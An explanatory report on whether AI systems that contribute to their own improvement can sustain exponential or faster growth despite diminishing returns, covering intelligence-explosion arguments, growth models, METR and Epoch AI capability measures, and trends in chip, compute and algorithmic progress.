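# Can self-improving AI sustain exponential growth despite diminishing returns in computing?

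## The feedback argument and its basic terms

Artificial intelligence (AI) improves as engineers design faster chips, companies build larger data centres, and researchers find better ways to train AI programs. AI systems now do some of this work themselves, mostly by writing and testing code. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research produces better AI, progress may reinforce itself. Since the 1960s, a number of mathematicians, philosophers and economists have argued that such a loop could make machines far more intelligent than humans. The main objection is that improvements become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so each round of improvement takes more resources than the last. Whether growth can continue depends on which of these tendencies is stronger, and for how long.

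### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave the argument its classic form. According to Muehlhauser's timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), Good described the mechanism in 1959 and named it an "intelligence explosion" only later. The name comes from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in all intellectual activities. The argument itself takes him a single sentence, which unpacks into four premises:

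1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. A machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity can therefore design better machines than people can.
3. Those better machines can do the same in their turn, so the process repeats.
4. Each round of improvement yields enough extra design ability to power the next.

Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow and would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

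Few people would deny that designing machines takes intellect, and the second premise follows from Good's definition. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) gave partial support for the third in *The Singularity*, arguing that if people designed the machine, and it designs better than people do, then it can design something better than itself. The claim that each round powers the next is harder to support, and Good's passage contains no argument for it. His closest remark, a little further on, is about cost. Some of his contemporaries had said that nobody would bother to build a machine with ordinary human abilities, since having children is easier. Good replied that if such a machine were possible, it could probably be made ultraintelligent "at double the cost". This is a guess about the cost of one step up from human level, and it doesn't cover the steps after that.

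Chalmers calls the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards it as the most crucial assumption in the argument and shows how it could fail. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might yield only a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent in the one after, and so on. These gains compound to a total of about 21 per cent, so there is no explosion even though the improvements never stop. Good's first three premises hold in this case. They also hold if every generation gains 10 per cent, but then a hundred generations multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000.

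Chalmers supports the thesis with the example of Alan Turing, the computing pioneer. He suggests that a fairly small difference in design ability between Turing and an average person made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is a single observation from the start of computing, before anyone had made the easy discoveries. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing such machines. Thorstad is right that one early case cannot show what happens after many rounds of improvement. But Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only for one kind of system over a limited number of rounds, say a hundred, so the dispute becomes one about how long proportionate gains last.

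Whether the argument succeeds also depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that for any measure on which it succeeds, there is almost certainly a rescaled one, perhaps logarithmic, on which it fails. Economists and engineers who study the question therefore start with computing, which they can count.

### Chips, algorithms and effective compute

Computing for AI improves in three ways. Manufacturers make chips that perform more operations per second. Companies install more chips. Researchers find better algorithms, the step-by-step procedures a computer follows to learn from data or solve a problem, which let a program reach the same ability with fewer operations. Researchers measure computation in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers. The physical compute of a training run (the long calculation that produces an AI model) is the number of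 chips, times the FLOP each performs per second, times the length of the run in seconds.

Algorithmic efficiency, written A, is the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. If better algorithms halve the compute needed, A doubles. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by A.

Suppose a company trains a model for 100 days on 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, for a total of about 8.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. For the next model, it buys twice as many chips, each 1.5 times as fast, and its researchers halve the compute needed to reach a given capability. A second 100-day run then uses three times the physical compute, about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Its effective compute is six times that of the first run, because the three gains multiply (2 × 1.5 × 2). With the old algorithms, the company would have needed about 5.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to get the same result.

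Actual growth has been faster than in this example. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 and that algorithmic efficiency roughly triples each year. Together these imply that effective compute grows 12- to 15-fold a year, although data on training compute since 2024 are scarce.

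AI can feed back into each of the three factors, at very different speeds. An AI system that finds a better training method improves A immediately, on existing machines. A better chip design has to be manufactured before it has any effect. More chips require money, which AI companies raise from customers and investors as their products improve, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops of this sort to run more slowly. The algorithmic loop gets most of the attention because it could in principle run without new hardware.

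That possibility depends on an assumption implicit in the multiplication, that a better algorithm helps equally at every scale of computing. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that algorithmic progress has helped more at large scales. In an extreme case they describe, better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to exploit them. If the hardware stayed fixed, capability would eventually stop rising, however much the algorithms improved. They also offer a more hopeful reading, that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scales because compute was growing, and might have found others if it had not been.

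### Why diminishing returns do not settle the matter

Thorstad explains diminishing returns with the example of a fishing pond. The first fish are easy to catch because they live in the shallows and bite at anything. The remaining fish are deeper and warier, so the wait between catches grows from minutes to hours to days. Research likewise has diminishing returns when the same effort produces a smaller improvement than before or, equivalently, when each further improvement of the same proportional size takes more effort.

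It is tempting to conclude that growth must slow. It must if effort stays constant, but effort can grow too. Suppose that the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes a year, and that every later doubling requires 1.5 times as much research as the one before. The time each doubling takes then depends on what happens to research effort:

| Research effort | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
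|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 1 year | 1.5 years | 2.25 years | 3.4 years |
| Grows by half with each doubling | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year | 1 year |
| Doubles with each doubling | 1 year | 0.75 years | 0.56 years | 0.42 years |

Returns diminish equally fast in all three rows. Progress fades when effort is constant, is exponential when effort grows as fast as difficulty, and accelerates when effort grows faster.

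The chip industry was in roughly the middle position for decades. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Thorstad cites an economic review which found that the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the doublings continued because companies kept adding people and capital. He considers such growth in inputs unsustainable. That is hard to dispute for human effort, since the supply of engineers and money cannot grow at such rates indefinitely.

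In the feedback argument, AI provides another source of research effort. If AI systems do the research, and if doubling algorithmic efficiency lets the same chips do twice as much of it, then effort doubles with every doubling of A, as in the bottom row of the table. Both assumptions are highly uncertain. The outcome also depends on how quickly the research is assumed to get harder. If each doubling required 2.5 times as much research as the last, the intervals would lengthen to 1.25 and then 1.56 years, even with AI doing all the research.

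Thorstad replies that progress gets harder because of the problems themselves, whoever works on them, and that even mild diminishing returns become severe when they compound over many cycles. Both points are correct but incomplete, because research effort compounds too. He grants that diminishing productivity describes what a fixed amount of research achieves, which leaves open how much research AI systems might supply. The argument needs both the rate at which research productivity falls and the rate at which research effort grows, and the pond analogy covers only the first.

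### Speeding up, sustaining itself, growing without limit

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from running three claims together.

The weakest claim is that AI speeds up research. If AI tools made every researcher twice as productive and then improved no further as research aids, progress would be twice as fast as before. That may matter a great deal, but it would not by itself make progress keep accelerating.

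A stronger claim is that the growth rate of AI progress keeps rising even when human labour and computing hardware are held fixed, which economists call self-sustaining acceleration. Even automating all the research would not guarantee this. Cunningham and colleagues cite Good's famous sentence as an example of assuming that automation leads to an explosion, and point out that the explosion may not happen if ideas get harder to find or some other input runs short.

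The strongest claim is that capability grows without bound, as in the "speed explosion" Chalmers describes. Suppose that processors double in speed for every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are AI systems running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series of doublings is complete within four years. Chalmers says that the laws of physics forbid this. He defends the prospect that speed and intelligence might approach the physical limits, whatever those are, and he thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near them. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time. Most writers use the phrase more loosely, as this report does, to mean a very rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI's contribution to its own improvement.

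Self-sustaining acceleration can be short-lived. Thorstad explains that if nine-tenths of a program's running time can be eliminated but the remaining tenth cannot be reduced, the program can become at most ten times faster. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, which they think is likely to produce "growth spurts". A spurt would meet the test for self-sustaining acceleration until the parts that AI could not improve limited further progress. World population is a cautionary example. It grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and Thorstad recalls a 1960 model in which it reached infinity by 2026. Forecasters now expect it to level off at about 11 billion.

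### What "recursive self-improvement" means

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but writers disagree about how much feedback the term requires. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from a model's capabilities to the improvement of models. Others use it only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic use it only for AI that improves itself with full autonomy. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, has published a note on this disagreement by two of the economists.

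Under an older definition, which Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, a system improves itself recursively only if it gets better at improving as well as at its tasks. Zhang and colleagues adopt Roman Yampolskiy's distinction between a weak form, in which a system optimises its performance within a fixed method and runs into diminishing returns, and a strong form, in which the method of improvement itself improves. They place virtually all present self-improving language models in the weak category.

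Two people who agree on every fact about AI research in 2026 can disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun, because one means programmers using AI to write code and the other means a laboratory without humans. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work for this reason. This report uses it broadly to mean AI systems contributing to the research that produces more capable AI systems, whatever share of the work humans still do. There is little doubt that this is already happening, but it is still unclear how strong the effect is and how long it can last.

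The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which some people take as proof that intelligence can be far more efficient than it is on today's computers. Others think this figure suggests that evolution has already come close to the physical limits of efficiency, which would leave machines less room to improve than the feedback argument requires.

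## What sustained exponential growth means

A quantity grows exponentially when it rises by the same percentage in every equal period, so that each doubling takes as long as the one before. Such growth can be slow. A savings account that pays 2 per cent interest a year, for example, takes 35 years to double. AI progress stays exponential only if its doubling time holds steady. Progress is slower than exponential if doublings take longer and longer, and faster than exponential if they take less and less time. On some assumptions, a quantity that grows faster than exponentially would mathematically become infinite by a specific date.

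### The growth exponent

Economists who model the feedback usually start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the quantity that grows, for instance algorithmic efficiency. The left-hand side is the amount A gains per unit of time, and k is a constant that sets the pace. The growth exponent p (r in many papers) is the strength of the feedback, meaning how much faster A grows as it gets larger. It combines the extra research that a better AI supplies with the rate at which ideas get harder to find. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before.

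In the five cases below, A starts at 1 and first doubles after one year.

| Growth exponent p | First four doublings, in years | A after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 1, 1.41, 2, 2.83 | 26 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1,024 |
| 1.1 | 1, 0.93, 0.87, 0.81 | about 65,000 (infinite after 14.9 years) |
| 2 | 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 | infinite after 2 years |

With p at 0, A gains the same amount every year, which is linear growth. Between 0 and 1, growth is faster than linear but slower than exponential. Above 1, each doubling takes a fixed fraction of the time the last one took, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. The curve is a hyperbola, and mathematicians call the date at which it becomes infinite a singularity. Even an exponent of 1.1 produces one, but if the first doubling takes a year, the first four take 3.6 years, compared with 4 under exponential growth,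 and noisy data could easily hide that difference.

Hyperbolic growth has a precedent in world population. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) cites the economist Michael Kremer's finding that over the last million years the population's growth rate was roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. The 1960 model in which population reached infinity by 2026 was also hyperbolic, and it failed. Ord doubts that anyone who uses such equations for AI expects a real infinity. They claim that a hyperbola may fit a substantial part of the curve better than an exponential does, and that something the equation omits will determine growth before the predicted infinity.

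### Solomonoff's model

Chalmers describes a speed explosion in which AI systems double the speed of their own processors in two years, then one, then six months. Ord summarizes a much older model the same way. In the equation, this is again the case p = 2, with the first doubling taking two years and speed becoming infinite after four.

The model comes from Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, whose own version includes money. He followed two quantities, both of which start at 1. One is c, the size of the computer science community, machines included. The other is x, the computing power that a dollar buys. Spending at a yearly rate R adds machines to the community:

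dc/dt = Rx

The community in turn makes computing cheaper, at a percentage rate proportional to its size:

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Solomonoff chose the constant a so that the human community alone would double x every four years. Together the equations give

dc/dt = R + a(c² − 1)/2

and the c² in the last term produces the singularity. More researchers make machines cheaper, and cheaper machines mean more researchers.

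If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community. Solomonoff calculated that c then becomes infinite after 4.6 years. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5 years. Cutting the budget a hundredfold delays the date by 17 years but does not remove it, because it results from the form of the equations.

Solomonoff also put dollar figures on the model. In 1985 he guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost 10 million dollars, so ten thousand such machines, his estimate of the whole community, would cost 100 billion. Forty years of falling prices would bring that down to about 100 million. If 10 million dollars a year were then spent, the model would reach infinity about 11 years later. Solomonoff called infinity "a bit high" and expected the community to grow at least a hundredfold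 in that time. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, since the industry had managed this only by moving to radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

Solomonoff's model also assumes that a community of a given size always improves computing by the same percentage each year, which is at least as doubtful. Chip research hasn't worked that way, because its productivity has long been falling. If each percentage gain takes more work than the last, the model reaches infinity later, and if the work grows fast enough, it never does.

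### The border between exponential and infinite

In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) looked for the weakest feedback that would still produce a singularity. He first assumed that every addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, computer speed then grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. But if computers add it at a rate proportional to their speed, both knowledge and speed become infinite at a finite date. Moravec thought this assumption too optimistic, because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, so he tried weaker ones. Growth was only exponential when speed rose in proportion to knowledge, but the singularity returned when computing power rose as the square of knowledge.

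Four years later he found the narrow strip in between. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, tried

dA/dt = A(1 + log A)

Here each doubling of A adds a fixed amount to the percentage growth rate, whereas an exponent above 1 would multiply the rate by a fixed factor. The time each doubling takes eventually shrinks like the series 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, whose sum has no limit, so A does not become infinite at any finite date. It grows as a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially. Squaring the bracket would make the sum finite and bring back the singularity.

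Growth that never becomes infinite in finite time is not necessarily slower than growth that does. If three curves start at A = 1 with the same initial growth rate, then by time 5 the plain exponential has reached 148, the curve with p = 1.1 has reached 1,024, and Moravec's double exponential has reached about 10⁶⁴. The p = 1.1 curve becomes infinite at time 10, but it overtakes the double exponential only in the last instant before then.

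The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred double-exponential growth to hyperbolic growth. According to Ord, he found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge, and he thought double-exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data. He justified the equation by supposing that each of A AI researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because researchers learn a little from one another, which makes total progress proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile. The range of equations that produce this kind of growth is so narrow that slight losses from duplicated work, or from ideas running out, could push growth out of it.

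Ord generalises the question by replacing A^p with any function f(A). The time A takes to rise by a small amount dA is dA/f(A), so the time it takes to rise from its starting level A₀ to infinity is the sum of all these intervals:

∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If f stays positive and this integral is finite, a singularity follows. Ord calls this the blow-up condition.

The integral runs over every level of A up to infinity, so measurements over a limited range cannot show whether the condition holds. Ord imagines a capability that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. An economist who fitted the equation with p to these figures would find a hyperbola. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. This is faster than exponential, but A would remain finite at every date.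 Ord still counts a measured exponent above 1 as limited evidence for an explosion.

### Feedback in steps

All these equations treat feedback as instantaneous. In practice, engineers must finish each AI system before it can help build its successor. Ord compares this to a microphone that picks up sound from its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. These steps are so short that people hear a smooth howl, but the steps in AI development can last months or years.

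Ord calls the time for one pass round the loop the generation time. If it is fixed, infinite growth is impossible, because only finitely many passes fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount. For example, suppose each pass adds A² to A, starting from A = 1. The continuous version of this rule becomes infinite after one unit of time. In steps of one unit, A grows double-exponentially, from 1 to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million, but it always stays finite.

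Ord proves that a process of this kind has a singularity exactly when it meets two conditions:

1. The generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total. Ord names this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes about motion.
2. The gains from all the passes add up to more than any finite limit.

A singularity requires both that A grow without limit and that the passes take a finite total time, and neither condition can make up for failing the other. If the nth pass takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power A, the gains are enormous, but the times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … have no finite sum, so there is no singularity. If the nth pass instead takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A, the gains shrink, but their sum has no upper limit and the times have a finite sum, so A becomes infinite in a finite time. In theory, Solomonoff's loop meets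 both conditions because faster chips shorten each cycle.

A shrinking doubling time is therefore a poor warning sign of infinite growth. Each pass in the A² example takes one unit of time, but the doubling time falls towards zero because each pass contains more doublings than the last. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

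The theorem rules out a literal infinity, which hardly anyone forecasts, so it matters more for what it shows about the acceleration before that point. Larger gains per cycle can make growth faster than exponential for a while, even if every cycle takes the same amount of time. But growth can approach infinity at a finite date only if the cycles keep getting shorter, and engineers can measure how long a cycle takes.

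### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Among the loops he considers, developing a successor to the machines that print the finest chip patterns takes decades, and developing a better method for the large initial stage of training takes months. An AI system can redesign its scaffold, the surrounding software through which it uses tools, in seconds. But the fastest loops improve only a small part of the whole, so they should run out of useful changes quickly unless the slower ones advance as well.

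In a made-up example, each pass doubles A, the first pass takes a year, and each later pass takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. With no minimum pass time, the passes add up to ten years, at which point A is infinite. If no pass can take less than three months, the cycle reaches that floor after 14 passes, in a little under eight years, when A is about 16,000 times its starting level. From then on, A doubles every three months. At ten years it is about 8 million times its starting level, compared with 1,024 times if every pass had taken a year.

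Ord expects an intelligence explosion with such a floor to go through several phases. At first, people do the research and growth is exponential at a human pace. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs. Once the generation time reaches its floor, growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, A levels off near a ceiling. This ceiling could come from the limits of silicon chips, neural networks (the kind of program behind today's AI) or the available training data. Ord stresses that growth may stop well short of the best intelligence possible.

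Self-sustaining acceleration occurs in the second of these phases, and sustained exponential growth in the third. If growth stopped accelerating, that would not mean the feedback had failed, since it may have reached its maximum speed. The third phase also depends on the assumption that each pass keeps improving A by the same proportion, which Ord calls plausible but does not test. If each pass added only a fixed amount, growth at the floor would be linear. If the proportional gains shrank as research got harder, the fast exponential growth would be brief or would never appear.

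Slower kinds of growth can still be harmful. Ord points out that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the growth curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. Companies and governments would have a tenth of the time to respond to each advance.

### What counts as exponential depends on the measure

So far, A has been a quantity with a natural scale, but intelligence has no such scale, so the same progress can look exponential on one measure and linear on another. Ord illustrates this with chess Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player's odds of winning are about ten to one. If a chess program gains 100 points a year, its rating grows linearly, but its odds of beating a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 1.8 each year. Both descriptions are correct because Elo ratings measure those odds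 on a logarithmic scale.

Switching to a logarithmic scale changes the growth exponent from 1 to 0, and it can make double-exponential growth look exponential. A singularity remains, because when a quantity becomes infinite, so does its logarithm. Chalmers concedes that his argument would succeed on some measures of intelligence and fail on others. His concession therefore applies to the rate of growth but not, for rescalings of this kind, to whether intelligence becomes infinite at a finite date.

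The same ambiguity affects the two most widely quoted measures of AI progress. The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score for each model to compare models over time. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before they answer. Models without this ability have gained 6 points a year. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 137 at the start of the period, and its o3 scored 147 in April 2025.

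In November 2026, the record ECI score was 174, held by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Growth of 14 points a year from o1-mini's score would have reached only about 167 by then. However, small differences between older and newer scores deserve little weight because Epoch AI has changed the statistical model behind the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*).

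METR's time horizon grows very differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the time people typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. The paper put the horizon of the best models at the time, such as o3, at about 110 minutes and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on a report in The Information, states that by November 2026 recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, had a horizon of about one human work week and the doubling time had fallen to about 3.6 months.

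Between o3 and the models of autumn 2026, the horizon grew about twentyfold while the best ECI score rose by less than a fifth. These figures are compatible because the ECI score can rise by a fixed number of points each time the horizon doubles, much as a fixed number of Elo points corresponds to a fixed multiple of the odds. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and the best ECI score rises 14 points a year, each doubling corresponds to about four points.

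The work-week horizon is less certain than the earlier values. METR's previous set of tasks went up to only 16 hours of human time, and Ord notes that METR explicitly warned against using it to estimate longer horizons. METR has since extended the set, but Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, say these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR estimates that the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones. An error in those estimates would carry over into the horizon.

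A change of slope is easier to interpret than the slope itself, since it appears on both scales. Epoch AI found that the ECI frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, and that METR's horizons began to grow 40 per cent faster in October 2024. There may have been another change since. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises a METR study of Anthropic, which found that, once unreleased models were counted, scores on the company's own index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (range 1.5 to 2.8). One or two such shifts amount to a faster pace, but self-sustaining acceleration would require the pace to keep rising.

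### Why an infinite time horizon would not mean unlimited intelligence

A model's time horizon could become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that METR calculates the horizon by fitting a curve to the model's success rate on tasks of increasing length and finding the length at which that rate falls to one half. Suppose, for simplicity, that a model has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of human work. It will complete a 69-hour task half the time. Halving the chance of a mistake doubles the horizon to about 138 hours. If the model stops making fatal mistakes, its horizon becomes infinite, but its success rate on the 69-hour task has only risen from the original 50 per cent to 100 per cent.

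Ord likens the horizon to the mean time between failures that engineers use to rate equipment. He compares an infinite horizon to the infinity that the first mathematical description of a black hole gave at its outer boundary, which later turned out to be an artefact of the coordinates. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in METR's set. It might still be poor at learning from experience or at original work, and another model might solve much harder problems with much less computing. Ord argues that an infinite horizon would also do little to bring about a singularity in AI research, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can manage, not how fast it works.

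The kinds of task in the set therefore matter a lot. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges that the original tasks all came from software engineering or research. The November 2026 update includes tasks that need more judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

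Data from inside AI companies support the same conclusion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for its own research tasks. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizon on those tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implied. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer has to be able to mark them. His OpenAI data cover only four months, and he had little data from Anthropic for comparison. Still, the OpenAI tasks are the kind of work that would have to speed up for the feedback loop to run, and exponential growth on METR's chart does not establish that the horizon on such work is growing exponentially.

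Algorithmic efficiency avoids part of this difficulty because doubling it has a definite meaning. But Ord points out that a model of efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, not in intelligence. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check. He suggests that without such checks, performance might level off even with unlimited effective compute.

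## How far hardware and algorithms have compounded

Chips have become faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient by a fairly steady percentage each year for several decades, and training methods seem to have improved faster still. People who expect AI progress to keep compounding can cite this record. But most of the recent growth in computing came from buying more chips and electricity, and the gains from algorithms are harder to separate from that growth than the usual figures suggest.

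### Better chips

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip grows 41 per cent a year. The speed of AI chips has risen almost as fast. Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the increase at 36 per cent a year for arithmetic on 16-bit numbers, and credits higher transistor counts, other advances in manufacturing, and designs specialised for AI. Epoch AI estimates that the raw number of operations per second rose only about 20 per cent a year, and that chips gained more from circuits built for the arithmetic of neural networks and from shorter number formats. Designers have already gone from 32 bits to 16 and then to 8, so they can shorten the formats only a few more times.

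Koomey's law is the observation that the number of operations a computer performs per joule doubles at regular intervals. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a doubling time of about two years for leading AI chips. Nvidia's H100, which analysts now use as a unit of computing capacity, can perform up to 1.4 × 10¹² operations per joule.

The price of computing has also fallen. Epoch AI calculates that the average dollar spent on AI chips bought 49 per cent more performance each year from 2023 to 2025, compared with a longer-run rate of about 30 per cent for leading chips. Within that period, performance per dollar rose only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Three years with one such changeover are weak evidence that the underlying trend has sped up. All these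 figures are based on manufacturers' peak ratings, which real programs rarely reach.

### More chips

AI companies have expanded their computing much faster than chips have improved. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) collected data on 500 machines and found that the performance of the leading ones grew 2.5-fold a year between 2019 and 2025. Both the number of chips in each machine and the performance of each chip grew 1.6-fold a year.

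This even split overstates the improvement in chips, because newer ones also cost more and draw more power. Power demand doubled every year and hardware cost grew 1.9-fold a year, while performance per watt, including cooling and other overheads, improved only 1.34-fold. On these figures, a company with a constant hardware budget would have increased its computing about 1.3-fold a year, doubling it every two and a half years instead of every nine months. xAI's Colossus, the record holder at the end of the period, had over 50 times the performance of Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, but it had 7 times as many chips and needed about 23 times as much power.

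Pilz and colleagues estimate that their data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity, but other measurements show similar growth. According to Epoch AI, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about 16-fold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, while performance per dollar rose 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and its *AI data centers* reports a doubling time of ten months for the record in power capacity. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2024 and again in 2025, and that its computing capacity grew about fourfold a year. The table converts these figures to annual growth.

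| What grew | Computing | Purchased input | Left for better chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 | 2.5× | 2.0× electricity | 1.3× |
| The same machines, by cost | 2.5× | 1.9× money | 1.3× |
| AI chips sold worldwide, 2023–2025 | 3.8× | 2.7× money | 1.4× |
| Largest single data centre, since mid-2024 | 3.3× | 2.3× electricity | 1.4× |
| OpenAI, 2024–2025 | 4× | 3× electricity | 1.3× |

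On a logarithmic scale, which lets multiplied factors be added, more money or electricity accounts for 70 to 80 per cent of the growth in every row. Better chips account for the rest, and even those improvements depended on the chip industry's growing research effort.

The world total has grown at a similar pace. Emberson put its growth at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 in *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), the world's AI chips in January 2026 would together have needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Growth has slowed since the surge that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in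 2023. There are hints of a further slowdown, but Epoch AI does not consider them statistically significant and thinks they may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the machines' computing power, partly because the runs have become longer. Epoch AI estimates that this compute has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020. Pilz and colleagues cite a finding that the largest runs became 1.4 times as long each year. That trend cannot continue indefinitely if companies want to keep releasing new models.

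### How researchers infer algorithmic progress

Algorithms don't have rated speeds and prices as chips do, so researchers estimate how much a model should have gained from extra compute alone and attribute the rest of its gain to better algorithms.

Suppose that with 2020 methods, every tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score. A 2023 model uses ten times the compute of a 2020 model and scores 25 points higher. The extra compute accounts for 10 of those points. Gaining the other 15 with 2020 methods would have taken a further 1.5 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of compute, or about 32 times as much. Algorithmic efficiency has therefore risen about 32-fold in three years, or about 3.2-fold a year.

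The answer is sensitive to how many points a tenfold increase in compute is assumed to add. If it adds 12, the same two scores imply growth of 2.3-fold a year, and if it adds 8, they imply 5.1-fold. The remainder also includes everything else that raised the score, such as cleaner training text or practice on similar questions, and any error in the compute estimates.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, applied this reasoning to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They measured how well each model predicted text, and started from an equation that other researchers had fitted to training runs:

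L = E + a/N^m + b/D^n

L is the prediction error, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that no model can remove, and a, b, m and n are constants. Ho and colleagues treated better algorithms as a fixed percentage increase in N and D every year, as though newer models had more parameters and more training text than they really did. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the gains in N and D multiply.

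The researchers found that the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency thus grew nearly threefold a year, although extra compute contributed even more to progress over the period. They assumed steady growth in their model, so the result is not evidence that progress was steady. They also tried versions in which algorithms changed the exponents m and n, which would make an improvement worth more in larger training runs. These versions fitted the data about as well.

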